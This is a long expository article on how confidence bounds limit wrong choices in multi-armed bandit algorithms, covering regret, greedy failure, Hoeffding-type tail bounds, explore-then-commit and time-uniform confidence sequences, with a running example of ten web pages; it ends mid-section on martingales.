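# How confidence bounds on estimated rewards limit wrong choices in bandit algorithms

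## The bandit problem and what counts as a wrong choice

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards are unknown, and sees only the reward of the option it picks. The name goes back to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how mice and then people learn, commissioned a slot machine with two levers, each with an unknown pay-off. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to medical trials that keep assigning treatments without using the evidence as it comes in. Companies now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines, adverts and prices.

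Each pick earns a reward and adds one observation about the option picked. Picking the option that has done best so far earns the most if the estimates are right, but only picking the others can show that the estimates are wrong.

Suppose a shop has ten versions of a product page and shows one version to each visitor. A click on the "buy" button earns a reward of 1, and no click earns 0. Version 1 draws a click from 55% of visitors and each of the other nine from 45%, though the shop does not know this. Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple. A traditional test would split the visitors equally and compare the results at the end, whereas a bandit algorithm shifts visitors towards the better versions during the test. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used the same ten averages as a test problem and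 counted it among the hard ones, because the rewards are noisy and the differences small. The running example from here on has ten arms (the page versions), rewards between 0 and 1, and a best arm whose average reward is 0.1 higher than that of each other arm.

### The model and the cost of a wrong choice

Each option is an arm, and K is the number of arms. The learner plays one arm per round for n rounds, and n is called the horizon. Each play of arm i yields a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, whose average, μᵢ, is the arm's true mean. A bandit with fixed reward distributions is called "stochastic". Assuming fixed distributions is an idealisation because it treats each visitor as a fresh random draw from one unchanging population. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) makes the same assumption in a similar example about news headlines.

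The learner never observes μᵢ. It has only the rewards seen so far from arm i, and their average, the empirical mean, serves as its estimate. Let arm 1 be the best arm. The gap of arm i is then

Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ,

which is 0 for the best arm and 0.1 for each of the other nine in the running example. Finally, Nᵢ(n) is the number of times the learner plays arm i in n rounds. This number is random even if the learner follows a rule with no randomness in it, because each pick depends on earlier rewards.

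Regret measures the total cost of not knowing the best arm in advance. It is the sum, over all plays, of the gaps of the arms played. Grouping the rounds by arm turns this sum into R(n) = Σᵢ Δᵢ Nᵢ(n), since each of the Nᵢ(n) plays of arm i contributes the same Δᵢ. The gaps are constants, so taking expectations on both sides gives

E[R(n)] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(n)].

Expected regret is therefore the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this identity the basis of almost every proof about stochastic bandits. To bound the regret, it is enough to bound how often the learner plays each worse arm.

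With 10,000 visitors, a shop that splits them equally shows each inferior page 1,000 times and has a regret of 9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 900 clicks. A shop that settles on one inferior page from the start loses 1,000, and one that always shows version 1 loses nothing. Regret counts true means and not the clicks that actually came in, so a lucky streak on a bad page does not reduce it. (Usage varies. Some authors call this quantity pseudo-regret and keep "regret" for its expectation.)

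### Why the best average is not enough

The obvious rule, called greedy or "follow the leader", is to try every arm once and from then on play the arm with the highest empirical mean. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the classic example of its failure. Two arms each pay 0 or 1, and the learner has one sample of each. If the better arm returned 0 and the worse arm returned 1, the learner plays the worse arm forever. The worse arm's average can fall, but it always stays above the better arm's average of 0 because it includes that first success.

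The same thing often happens in the running example. The best page fails to draw a click from its first visitor with probability 0.45, and at least one of the other nine pages draws a click from its first visitor with probability 1 − 0.55⁹, or about 0.995. The greedy rule therefore has a probability of about 0.45 of never showing the best page again after that page's first visitor. Over 10,000 visitors, this event alone adds roughly 448 to the expected regret, and the figure grows in proportion to the horizon.

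The learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates, because it keeps playing an arm whose average is too high, which brings the average down, but stops playing an arm whose average is too low.

More trial plays at the start help less than one might expect. With ten plays of each page, the best one draws no clicks only about once in 2,900 runs, but the greedy rule can also abandon it when it does draw some. An exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* sketches an argument for two arms with gap Δ, each played N₀ times at the start. With a probability that does not depend on Δ, the better arm's average after these plays is more than Δ below the worse arm's true mean. This requires N₀ to be at most of order 1/Δ², since more data makes such a large underestimate improbable. Separately, with probability at least of order Δ, the worse arm's running average never drops more than Δ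 below its true mean. When both happen, the greedy rule never returns to the better arm. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023). They were surprised to find none in the earlier literature, where the failure of the greedy rule had been mostly folklore.

Adding a margin for uncertainty fixes the asymmetry. Suppose the learner scores each arm by its empirical mean plus 1/√s, where s is the number of times it has played that arm. An arm can then score highly either because its mean is high or because it has been played few times. If the best page has had one visitor and no click, it scores 0 + 1 = 1. A rival with 100 visitors and an average of 0.45 scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the learner returns to the best page and collects data that can correct its estimate.

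This margin is still too small. If the best page draws no click from its first five visitors (a 2% chance), its score falls to 0.447. The scores of its rivals settle near 0.45, so the best page may never be shown again. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that, with margins of any constant confidence level, the chance that the worse of two arms gets all but a few plays does not shrink to zero as the horizon grows. The margin of a neglected arm has to keep growing slowly as the rounds pass, as it does under upper confidence bound (UCB) rules.

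Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, point out that exploration loses some reward in every run, while greed loses much only in the runs that lock onto a worse arm. Over a short horizon, the loss from greed may be smaller. Their rule scores each arm by (successes + α)/(plays + β), with α and β chosen so that a little-played arm starts with a score at least as high as the best true mean. In their simulations, the tuned rule matched or beat leading methods. The rule is not purely greedy, because the added counts work much like a margin that shrinks as an arm is played. It explores less than those methods but has a permanent chance of locking onto a worse arm. Pure greed can also do well when there are very many nearly optimal arms, or when the learner sees varied information about each visitor and the rewards depend on it in a simple way. Neither condition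 holds for ten unrelated pages and anonymous visitors.

Lai and Robbins (1985) proved, for certain families of reward distributions, that a rule which performs well across the family must in the long run play each worse arm at least about ln n / D times in n plays, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easily data distinguish that arm's rewards from the best arm's. They also found rules that attain this limit by scoring each arm with an upper confidence value, but the score depended on the arm's entire sequence of rewards and was generally hard to compute. Agrawal (1995) introduced scores that need only the arm's total reward so far and kept the logarithmic growth of regret, in some cases with a larger constant. Both results describe what happens as n goes to infinity. Auer and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound that holds after any number of plays, for any reward distributions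 on the interval from 0 to 1, and their rule, UCB1, became the standard reference point.

### Three different errors

The claim that an algorithm "rarely picks the wrong arm" can refer to a single round, a whole run or a final recommendation. A wrong choice is the play, in one round, of an arm that is not the best. In a clinical trial, this is the error that matters to the patient treated in that round. A misidentification is a run in which the learner settles on a worse arm for most of the horizon, and it matters most to someone who will run the experiment only once. A wrong recommendation occurs when the learner, after the last round, names an arm for future use that is not the best. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates this last case with a skin cream maker that tests several formulas before the launch and cares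 about the quality of the one it sells, not how the test subjects fared.

Suppose the chance of a wrong choice is exactly 2% in every round of the running example. Over 10,000 rounds the expected regret is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20. One algorithm with this error rate could scatter about 200 wrong choices through every run, so its regret would always be about 20. Another could choose the best arm in every round of 98% of runs and a worse arm in every round of the other 2%, with a regret of 1,000 in each of those. Both have the same per-round error and expected regret, but the first practically never misidentifies the best arm, while the second does so in one run out of fifty.

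A bound on expected regret places some limit on misidentification. If the learner plays worse arms in more than half of the rounds, the regret exceeds 0.05n, so by Markov's inequality the probability of such a run is at most E[R(n)]/(0.05n). For an expected regret of 20 and n = 10,000, this limit is 4%, which is a weak guarantee for someone with a single run. The limit can be close to the true probability. Fan and Glynn (2021) found in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that for algorithms tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins limit, the probability of regret proportional to n falls only at roughly the rate 1/n, which is close to the most that logarithmic expected regret permits.

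Low regret guarantees even less about any particular round. Suppose a learner always plays the best arm except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it plays a worse one. It makes 14 wrong choices in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 1.4. Its regret grows only logarithmically, yet it is certain to choose wrongly in round 8,192. Actual algorithms have a milder form of this problem. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual UCB margin, which grows with the logarithm of the round number, makes the learner return to worse arms infinitely often. They regard this as a serious defect in clinical trials, where later patients should get steadily better treatment.

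A bound on the chance of a wrong choice in each round does imply logarithmic regret. If the chance in round t is at most c/t for some constant c, then summing over n rounds gives at most about c ln n wrong choices in expectation. Auer and colleagues proved a per-round bound of this order for a rule that picks a random arm with a probability shrinking like 1/t and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward. They noted that this is a stronger kind of result than their regret bound for UCB1. However, the rule requires knowing in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best.

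A strategy can recommend the best arm reliably and still have high regret. A shop that divides 10,000 visitors equally among the ten pages and then picks the page with the best average will choose wrongly about 3 times in 100,000, by a normal approximation, but its regret during the test is 900. Low regret gives only a weak guarantee about the recommendation. Slivkins warns that a regret bound does not seem to carry over in general when the algorithm recommends the last arm played or the one with the highest empirical mean. It does carry over when the algorithm recommends arm i with probability Nᵢ(n)/n, because the expected gap of the recommended arm then equals E[R(n)]/n.

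Keeping regret low limits how reliable an algorithm's recommendation can be. Bubeck and colleagues considered three or more arms with 0-or-1 rewards and distinct means, none equal to 1. They proved that if an algorithm guarantees expected regret of order ε(n) on all such problems, then for some ordering of the arms the expected gap of its recommendation is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n)), where Δ is here the smallest gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The proof uses the possibility that the best and worst arms have both returned only zeros, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The probability of this shrinks exponentially in the number of times the learner has played them, and an algorithm with low regret cannot play an arm that looks bad many times. With regret of order ln n, the lower bound falls only as a power of n, whereas under equal sampling the expected gap of the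 recommended arm falls exponentially in n.

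## From a tail bound to a confidence width

Equal sampling becomes reliable so quickly because the average of many independent rewards is exponentially unlikely to lie far from its true mean. The bound on that chance depends on what one assumes about the rewards. Kristiadi (2025), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms*, compares bounds on the chance that at least three quarters of m fair coin tosses come up heads. Markov's inequality uses only the expected number of heads and gives 2/3 for every m. Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance and gives 4/m. The exponential bound derived below gives exp(−m/8). For 100 tosses, Chebyshev's bound is 1 in 25 and the exponential bound is about 1 in 270,000.

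### Sub-Gaussian rewards

A random reward X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

The left-hand side, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of the deviation X − μ. When λ is large and positive, the exponential function gives great weight to values far above the mean, so the expectation can stay within the limit only if such values are very rare. Negative λ does the same for values far below the mean. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies the condition with equality, which explains the name. The variance of a sub-Gaussian reward is at most σ². The exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, fails the condition for every σ because the expectation is infinite once λ is large enough.

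By Hoeffding's lemma, a reward that always lies between a and b is sub-Gaussian with constant (b − a)/2, so rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfy the condition with σ = 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári sketch the proof in an exercise. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of the reward's deviation from its mean. Both ψ and its first derivative are 0 at λ = 0 because the deviation has mean zero. The second derivative at λ is the variance of the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each value x by exp(λx) and rescaling. This distribution still lies on an interval of length b − a, so its variance is at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = (b − a)/2.

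For the ten pages of the running example, σ = 1/2 is almost right, since a click with probability 0.45 or 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.497. At a more realistic click rate of 2%, the standard deviation is only 0.14. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that bounds based on the range alone are often conservative in such cases, and widths that use the variance can be much narrower.

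### The bound and its inversion

Let μ̂ be the average of m independent rewards from one arm, each sub-Gaussian with constant σ. For any λ > 0, the average exceeds the true mean by ε or more exactly when exp(λ(μ̂ − μ)) is at least exp(λε). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its expectation divided by that level, so

P(μ̂ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λε) · E[exp(λ(μ̂ − μ))].

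Because the rewards are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of m factors, one for each reward, with λ/m in place of λ. The sub-Gaussian condition limits each factor to exp(λ²σ²/(2m²)) and therefore the product to exp(λ²σ²/(2m)). This gives

P(μ̂ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2m) − λε).

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so one can pick the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is λ = mε/σ², and the result is

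P(μ̂ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−mε²/(2σ²)).

The same argument with −λ gives the same bound for underestimates. This derivation is the Cramér–Chernoff method. For rewards between 0 and 1, where σ = 1/2, the bound becomes exp(−2mε²), which is Hoeffding's inequality.

Lattimore and Szepesvári reject the central limit theorem for designing bandit algorithms because it describes only the limit of infinitely many samples. Its normal approximation for averages would give a similar formula with less work, but the error of that approximation can shrink as slowly as 1/√m, and the probabilities that matter here are often far smaller than that. For example, if a page has a click rate of 1%, 100 visitors produce no clicks in 37% of cases, and the distribution of the number of clicks does not resemble a bell curve.

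To obtain a confidence width, set the bound equal to the failure probability δ and solve for ε:

w = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

The true mean is at most μ̂ + w with probability at least 1 − δ. Separately, it is at least μ̂ − w with probability at least 1 − δ. For both bounds to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, we allow each to fail with probability at most δ/2, so ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in w.

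With m = 100, δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the one-sided width is 0.5 × √(2 × 2.996/100), or about 0.122. If 48 of 100 visitors click, the shop can take 0.602 as an upper limit for the page's true click rate, with 95% confidence. This means that if the shop repeated the procedure many times with 100 visitors each, the true rate would exceed the limit computed each time in at most 5% of the repetitions. The derivation also assumes that m is fixed in advance, which is no longer true once earlier rewards influence how often the learner plays an arm.

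Halving the width takes four times as many visitors, but making the bound much less likely to fail widens it only moderately. With 100 visitors, cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.05% increases the two-sided width from 0.136 to 0.204. Chebyshev's inequality would give widths of 0.224 and 2.24, and the second is useless for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

The exponential bound is loose. At a true click rate of 50%, it gives a 5% probability that the average of 100 visitors falls short by 0.122 or more, but the actual probability is about 0.6%. Most of the difference comes from a factor of about σ/(ε√(2πm)) that is present in the tail of a normal distribution but that the Cramér–Chernoff method does not recover. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's 1963 inequalities until Talagrand supplied missing factors of this sort in 1995.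 Bandit algorithms mostly use the simpler form, which is easy to invert and holds for every sample size.

### Comparing two arms, then ten

A wrong choice depends on how the averages compare, so the next quantity to bound is the chance that a worse arm i looks at least as good as the best arm after m plays of each. This happens when the error in μ̂ᵢ minus the error in μ̂₁ is at least the gap Δᵢ. Each error is sub-Gaussian with constant σ/√m. For independent quantities the squares of the constants add up, so the difference has constant σ√(2/m). The tail bound then gives

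P(μ̂ᵢ ≥ μ̂₁) ≤ exp(−mΔᵢ²/(4σ²)).

For the shop's two pages, the bound on the chance of a wrong order after m visitors to each page is exp(−m/100). At m = 100 the bound is 37%, while the true chance is roughly 8%.

With ten pages, any of the nine worse ones could overtake the best. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. In Kristiadi's example, each of 50 students has a probability of at most 0.001 of getting a perfect grade, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 5%. The bound doesn't require the events to be independent, which matters here because all nine comparisons involve the same average for the best page.

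Explore-then-commit is the simplest algorithm this argument applies to. It plays each of the K arms m times, then plays the arm with the highest empirical mean until the horizon. Lattimore and Szepesvári trace the idea to Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 proposed spreading the forced plays over time, and to Francis Anscombe, who in 1963 studied a trial phase followed by a commitment in medical experiments. The algorithm commits to a wrong arm only if some worse arm's empirical mean is at least as high as the best arm's. In the running example, the union bound limits the chance of a wrong commitment to 9·exp(−m/100), which is at most 5% once m reaches 520.

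Another way to get a guarantee is to require every page's average to lie within Δ/2 = 0.05 of its true mean. The best page's average is then above the midpoint between the two true click rates and the other averages are below it, so the best page must have the highest average. Each of the ten averages can be too high or too low, so the total chance of failure is at most 20·exp(−mΔ²/2) = 20·exp(−m/200). Bringing this down to 5% takes 1,199 plays of each page, or 11,990 visitors, which is more than the shop's horizon of 10,000.

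Most of the extra plays are needed because the requirement on individual means counts harmless runs as failures. For two pages to appear in the wrong order, their errors must add up to at least Δ. This is most likely to happen when the best page's average is about Δ/2 too low and the other's is about Δ/2 too high. Each of these errors has a probability of at most exp(−mΔ²/(8σ²)). They are independent, so the probability of both is at most exp(−mΔ²/(4σ²)), which matches the bound for the direct comparison. The requirement on individual means fails if either error occurs alone, even when the order is still right. This halves the exponent and so roughly doubles the number of plays. The rest of the increase comes from counting errors in the harmless direction, such as an overestimate of the best page. If these were not counted, the number of plays would be 1,060.

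Most bandit algorithms nevertheless use separate widths, because these give conclusions that do not depend on the gaps. Suppose every average is within ε of its true mean, and let arm j have the highest average. Then μⱼ + ε ≥ μ̂ⱼ ≥ μ̂₁ ≥ μ₁ − ε, so arm j is at most 2ε worse than arm 1, the best arm. Kristiadi uses these inequalities to analyse explore-then-commit. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) analysed equal sampling in much the same way in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*. They proved that (2/ε²)·ln(2K/δ) plays of each arm are enough to find an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, this gives the same 1,199 plays per arm.

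The bound for the direct comparison assumed m plays of both arms, and the figure of 520 came from a gap that the shop does not know. A learner can also compute a separate width for each arm from that arm's number of plays alone, without knowing which arm is best or by how much. This works even if the arms have very different numbers of plays. Kandasamy, in *Stochastic Bandits*, proves the regret bound for UCB algorithms by considering the runs in which the relevant true means stay within these widths of their estimates and showing that all other runs are rare.

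### What the union bound wastes

The union bound counts a run once for every failure in it. If the best page is unlucky and four others overtake it, that run enters the sum four times. This overcounting is small when arms are sampled independently and each has its own width. If each of ten averages fails with probability 0.5%, the sum is 5%, and the exact chance of at least one failure is 4.89%. The overcounting is larger when the best page is compared directly with each of the other nine, because bad luck for the best page affects all nine comparisons.

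*A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) shows how to plan such comparisons with a fixed number of observations from each population when the variances are known. If we treat the click averages as normal, the best page has a 95% probability of having the highest average after about 290 plays of each page. The table compares this exact requirement with those from the bounds, for ten pages and for a thousand, again with a single best page and a gap of 0.1 to all others.

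| Method (5% chance of error) | Plays per page, 10 pages | Plays per page, 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, normal averages | about 290 | about 620 |
| Normal tails and union bound, direct comparisons | about 320 | about 750 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails and union bound, direct comparisons | 520 | 991 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails and union bound, every mean within 0.05 | 1,199 | 2,120 |
| Chebyshev's inequality and union bound, direct comparisons | 9,000 | 999,000 |

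For ten pages, the union bound adds about 30 plays per page and the looser tail bound adds another 200. With a hundred times as many pages, the sub-Gaussian figures less than double. To keep the total chance of error at δ, each of K possible failures can have a probability of at most δ/K. The sub-Gaussian bound on that probability falls exponentially in m, the number of plays per page, so dividing it by K takes extra plays proportional to ln K. In direct comparisons, each doubling of the number of pages adds about 69 plays per page. Chebyshev's bound falls only like 1/m, so the number of plays per page has to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

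In the confidence width, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ), or ln(2K/δ) for a two-sided statement. For 100 plays per page, the two-sided width rises from 0.136 for one page to 0.173 for ten and 0.230 for a thousand. The width has to increase somewhat for all the statements to hold together, because the largest of many errors tends to be larger than a typical one. Lattimore and Szepesvári show in an exercise that the expected maximum of K sub-Gaussian errors is at most σ√(2 ln K), whether or not the errors are independent. For independent normal errors, the maximum grows at this rate.

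Finding one good arm, however, does not require all the statements to hold at once. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour also give an algorithm, Median Elimination, that plays all remaining arms equally often in each stage and then discards the half with the lower averages. A stage succeeds if the best remaining arm, or one almost as good, ends up in the upper half, even if a few other arms are overrated. The total number of plays is of order (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ), without the factor ln K, and Even-Dar and colleagues note that this matches a known lower bound up to constants. Those constants are large. For the ten pages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first stage alone would need about 30,600 plays of each page, so the saving matters only when there are a great many arms.

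### The regret of explore-then-commit

The bound on wrong commitments leads directly to a bound on regret. During exploration, explore-then-commit plays each arm m times. Afterwards, it plays a worse arm i for the remaining n − mK rounds with probability at most exp(−mΔᵢ²/(4σ²)). Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

E[R(n)] ≤ m Σᵢ Δᵢ + (n − mK) Σᵢ Δᵢ exp(−mΔᵢ²/(4σ²)).

For the shop with 10,000 visitors and m = 520, exploration loses 468 clicks and the risk of a wrong commitment adds at most 24. The total is at most 492, compared with 900 for an equal split throughout. A 5% error limit is stricter than low regret requires. The bound on lost clicks is smallest, at about 456, when m is 422 and the chance of a wrong commitment is limited to 13%. When m is larger than that, showing every page to one more visitor loses more clicks than the lower risk saves.

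Lattimore and Szepesvári tested a version of this bound on two arms with normal rewards, a horizon of 1,000 and gaps from 0 to 1. With m chosen to suit each gap, the average regret over 100,000 runs was close to the bound. But choosing m this way requires knowing the gap, which is usually unknown. If m depends only on n and K, a value of order (n/K)^(2/3) keeps the regret to order K^(1/3)·n^(2/3) for every set of gaps, up to logarithmic factors. Kandasamy notes that no other fixed m does better in the worst case.

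The learner can avoid fixing m in advance by playing two arms alternately until the evidence favours one of them clearly enough. This restores logarithmic regret, but equal sampling still increases regret. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that if such a rule works well whatever the gap, its regret must in the long run grow at least like (4/Δ)·ln n. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the Lai–Robbins limit is half as large, (2/Δ)·ln n. To get closer to that limit, a learner has to play the arm that looks worse less often while it is still collecting evidence.

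## Keeping the bound valid when the data decide what is sampled

The confidence width assumes a number of plays fixed in advance, but in a bandit algorithm that number depends on the arm's earlier rewards. If a page does poorly with its first visitors, the algorithm shows it to few others, so a small sample often means that the early results were unluckily low. This dependence is strong in UCB rules, because they stop playing an arm as soon as its estimate plus margin drops below another arm's.

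Suppose the shop tracks one page for 10,000 visitors and recomputes the 95% upper limit for its click rate after each visitor. At any single sample size, the limit has a less than 1% chance of falling below the true rate, because the exponential bound is loose. The chance that this happens at least once during the 10,000 visits is roughly 14%, by a normal approximation. With no cap on the number of visitors, it is certain to happen. Lattimore and Szepesvári include an exercise in which the reader constructs a stopping rule, based only on the rewards seen so far, that always halts at a sample size where the fixed-sample bound is false.

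### The bias of empirical means

The same dependence distorts the estimates themselves. Suppose a greedy rule shows two pages to one visitor each, then shows the third visitor the page that did better, or page 1 after a tie. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) worked out this case exactly in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. The expected average after three visitors is μ₁ − ½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for page 1 and μ₂ − ½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for page 2. With true click rates of μ₁ = 55% and μ₂ = 45%, both averages are too low by 0.056 in expectation. The third visitor sees page 2 only if page 2 drew a click and page 1 did not, which leaves page 1's average at 0. Otherwise page 1 gets a second visitor, whose response tends to pull its average back towards the true rate.

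Nie and colleagues proved that the bias in a fixed arm's average is never upward after a fixed number of rounds, if the rule meets two conditions. Raising an arm's average, with all else equal, must not make the rule switch away from that arm. When the rule does not play an arm, that arm's rewards must not influence which of the others it plays. Greedy rules and the usual UCB rules satisfy both conditions. The bias comes from the same asymmetry that makes the greedy rule fail, which is that it corrects overestimates but not underestimates. In simulations with three normal arms and 500 rounds, the bias in the best arm's average soon vanished under a UCB rule but levelled off below zero under the greedy rule.

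A short calculation gives the size of the bias. Let Sᵢ be the total reward from arm i and Nᵢ its number of plays when the experiment ends. Each play adds μᵢ in expectation, whatever happened before it, so E[Sᵢ] = μᵢ · E[Nᵢ]. Since Sᵢ = μ̂ᵢNᵢ, rearranging gives

E[μ̂ᵢ] − μᵢ = −Cov(μ̂ᵢ, Nᵢ) / E[Nᵢ].

In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) proved this formula for experiments whose stopping time depends on the data. The bias is downward when an arm's average reward and its number of plays are positively correlated, as they are under any rule that favours arms with higher observed rewards.

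The bias can be upward instead of downward when the data determine when sampling stops or which arm is reported. If the shop shows a page with a 45% click rate until the first click and then stops, the expected average is 65%, because an early click ends sampling while the average is high. Choosing an arm for its high average also biases that average upward. If ten pages all have a true rate of 45% and each gets 100 visitors, the highest of the ten averages is expected to exceed 45% by about 8 percentage points. Shin and colleagues criticise the earlier paper as misleading for practitioners, who may conclude that the logged averages of a bandit algorithm are always biased downward. They proved that the net bias is upward for one UCB algorithm that stops when an arm stands out and then reports on that arm.

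A UCB rule needs a margin that the error in the average reward rarely exceeds, whatever sample size the rule reaches. The size of that margin depends on the tail of the error distribution as well as its mean, so correcting the average for its bias would not make the confidence bound valid again.

### A list of rewards written in advance

The simplest repair starts with an imaginary list for each page, written before the experiment begins, that gives the response of its first visitor, its second visitor and so on. When the algorithm shows page i for the s-th time, it reads entry s of list i. Rewards read this way have the same joint distribution as fresh draws, so anything one proves about the lists also holds for the real experiment.

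Let μ̂ᵢ,ₛ be the average of the first s entries on list i. For a fixed s, this is an average of s independent rewards, and the ordinary tail bound applies. The algorithm can only influence how far down the list it reads. After t rounds its estimate for page i is μ̂ᵢ,ₛ with s = Nᵢ(t), and this s is some number between 1 and the horizon n. If the bound fails at the sample size the algorithm has reached, it must fail at one of those n sizes. By the union bound, this has a probability of at most n times the failure probability for one size. Giving each size a share δ/n therefore makes the width

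w = σ√(2 ln(n/δ)/s),

and with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean stays below the upper limit in every round.

Conditioning on Nᵢ(t) = s can't replace the lists, because in the runs where page i has received exactly s visitors, its s rewards are no longer independent draws from the original distribution. The list argument avoids this problem because it never conditions on the sample size.

With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the width at 100 plays rises from 0.122 to 0.247, so an arm needs about four times as many plays to reach a given width.

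Many proofs for UCB rules still apply this argument in each round. Sharon and Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Reset Pathfinding*, study a learner that looks for the most reliable route through a network whose links fail at unknown rates. In episode t, the learner adds a margin of √(2 ln t/s) to the observed success rate of a link it has tried s times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error exceeds this margin with probability at most t⁻⁴ for a fixed s. A union bound over the at most t possible values of s gives a probability of at most t⁻³, which Sharon and Zhang use for each link.

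### Spreading δ over the sample sizes

The union need not give every sample size the same share of δ. If size s gets the share δ/(s(s + 1)), which is almost proportional to 1/s², the shares add up to exactly δ over all s from 1 to infinity, because 1/(s(s + 1)) = 1/s − 1/(s + 1) and the terms cancel in sequence. The horizon then drops out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean satisfies

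μ ≤ μ̂ₛ + σ√(2 ln(s(s + 1)/δ)/s) for every s ≥ 1.

This bound is time-uniform, meaning it holds at all sample sizes at once, so it also holds at a sample size that depends on the data. It covers only underestimates. Covering overestimates too doubles the failure probability to 2δ, so a two-sided guarantee at level δ needs 2s(s + 1)/δ inside the logarithm.

The one-sided width at 100 plays is again 0.247, because s(s + 1) is then about 10,000. The new width is narrower than the fixed-horizon width for fewer than 100 plays and wider for more.

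A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value simultaneously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. They show that a sequence of intervals has this property exactly when the interval is valid at every random time, whatever rule selects that time. A bandit algorithm needs this guarantee because how often it plays one arm also depends on the rewards of all the others.

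### Peeling time into doubling blocks

Both unions count neighbouring sample sizes as separate chances for the bound to fail. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of the first 1,000 rewards differs from the average of the first 1,001 by at most 0.001, so a bound that holds comfortably at one size almost always holds at the next. Peeling therefore takes the union over blocks of sample sizes.

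Within a block, a maximal inequality does the work. Let Sₛ be the sum of the first s deviations from the true mean. Then

P(Sₛ ≥ ε for some s ≤ m) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2mσ²)),

which is the same bound as for the final sum Sₘ alone. To see why, suppose the sum first reaches ε at some time before m. The remaining deviations have mean zero, so by convexity the expected value of exp(λSₘ) from that point on is still at least exp(λε). Hence E[exp(λSₘ)] is at least exp(λε) times the probability of ever reaching ε, and the rest of the Cramér–Chernoff argument goes through unchanged.

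Now let block k contain the sample sizes from 2ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ − 1, and give it the share δ/(k(k + 1)). The maximal inequality with m = 2ᵏ shows that the sum stays below σ√(2·2ᵏ·ln(k(k + 1)/δ)) throughout the block, except with that probability. Every s in the block satisfies 2ᵏ ≤ 2s, so dividing by s gives a width of at most

2σ√(ln(k(k + 1)/δ)/s), where k ≤ 1 + log₂ s.

The number of blocks is about ln s, so the logarithm now contains (ln s)² instead of s². The width therefore exceeds 1/√s only by a factor that grows like √(ln ln s).

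The gain at moderate sample sizes depends on the details. The limit on the sum is flat within each block, so in the block from 64 to 127 the width falls from 0.331 to 0.167, and at 100 plays it is 0.212. Howard and colleagues replace the flat limit by a sloping line in each block and then cover the lines with one smooth curve. For rewards with constant σ, they obtain the one-sided width

1.7σ√((ln ln(2s) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ))/s),

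which is 0.190 at 100 plays. Longer blocks mean fewer terms in the union, but a straight line then fits the ideal curve less well near the ends of each block. Their constants reflect a compromise between the two.

### Mixing martingales

Another approach avoids the union over sample sizes altogether. For a number λ, define

Mₛ(λ) = exp(λSₛ − λ²σ²s/2), with M₀(λ) = 1.

Each new reward X multiplies this quantity by exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²σ²/2). By the sub-Gaussian condition, the expected value of that factor is at most 1, whatever the earlier rewards were. The quantity is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, which is a non-negative process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. It is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays fair or unfavourable games.

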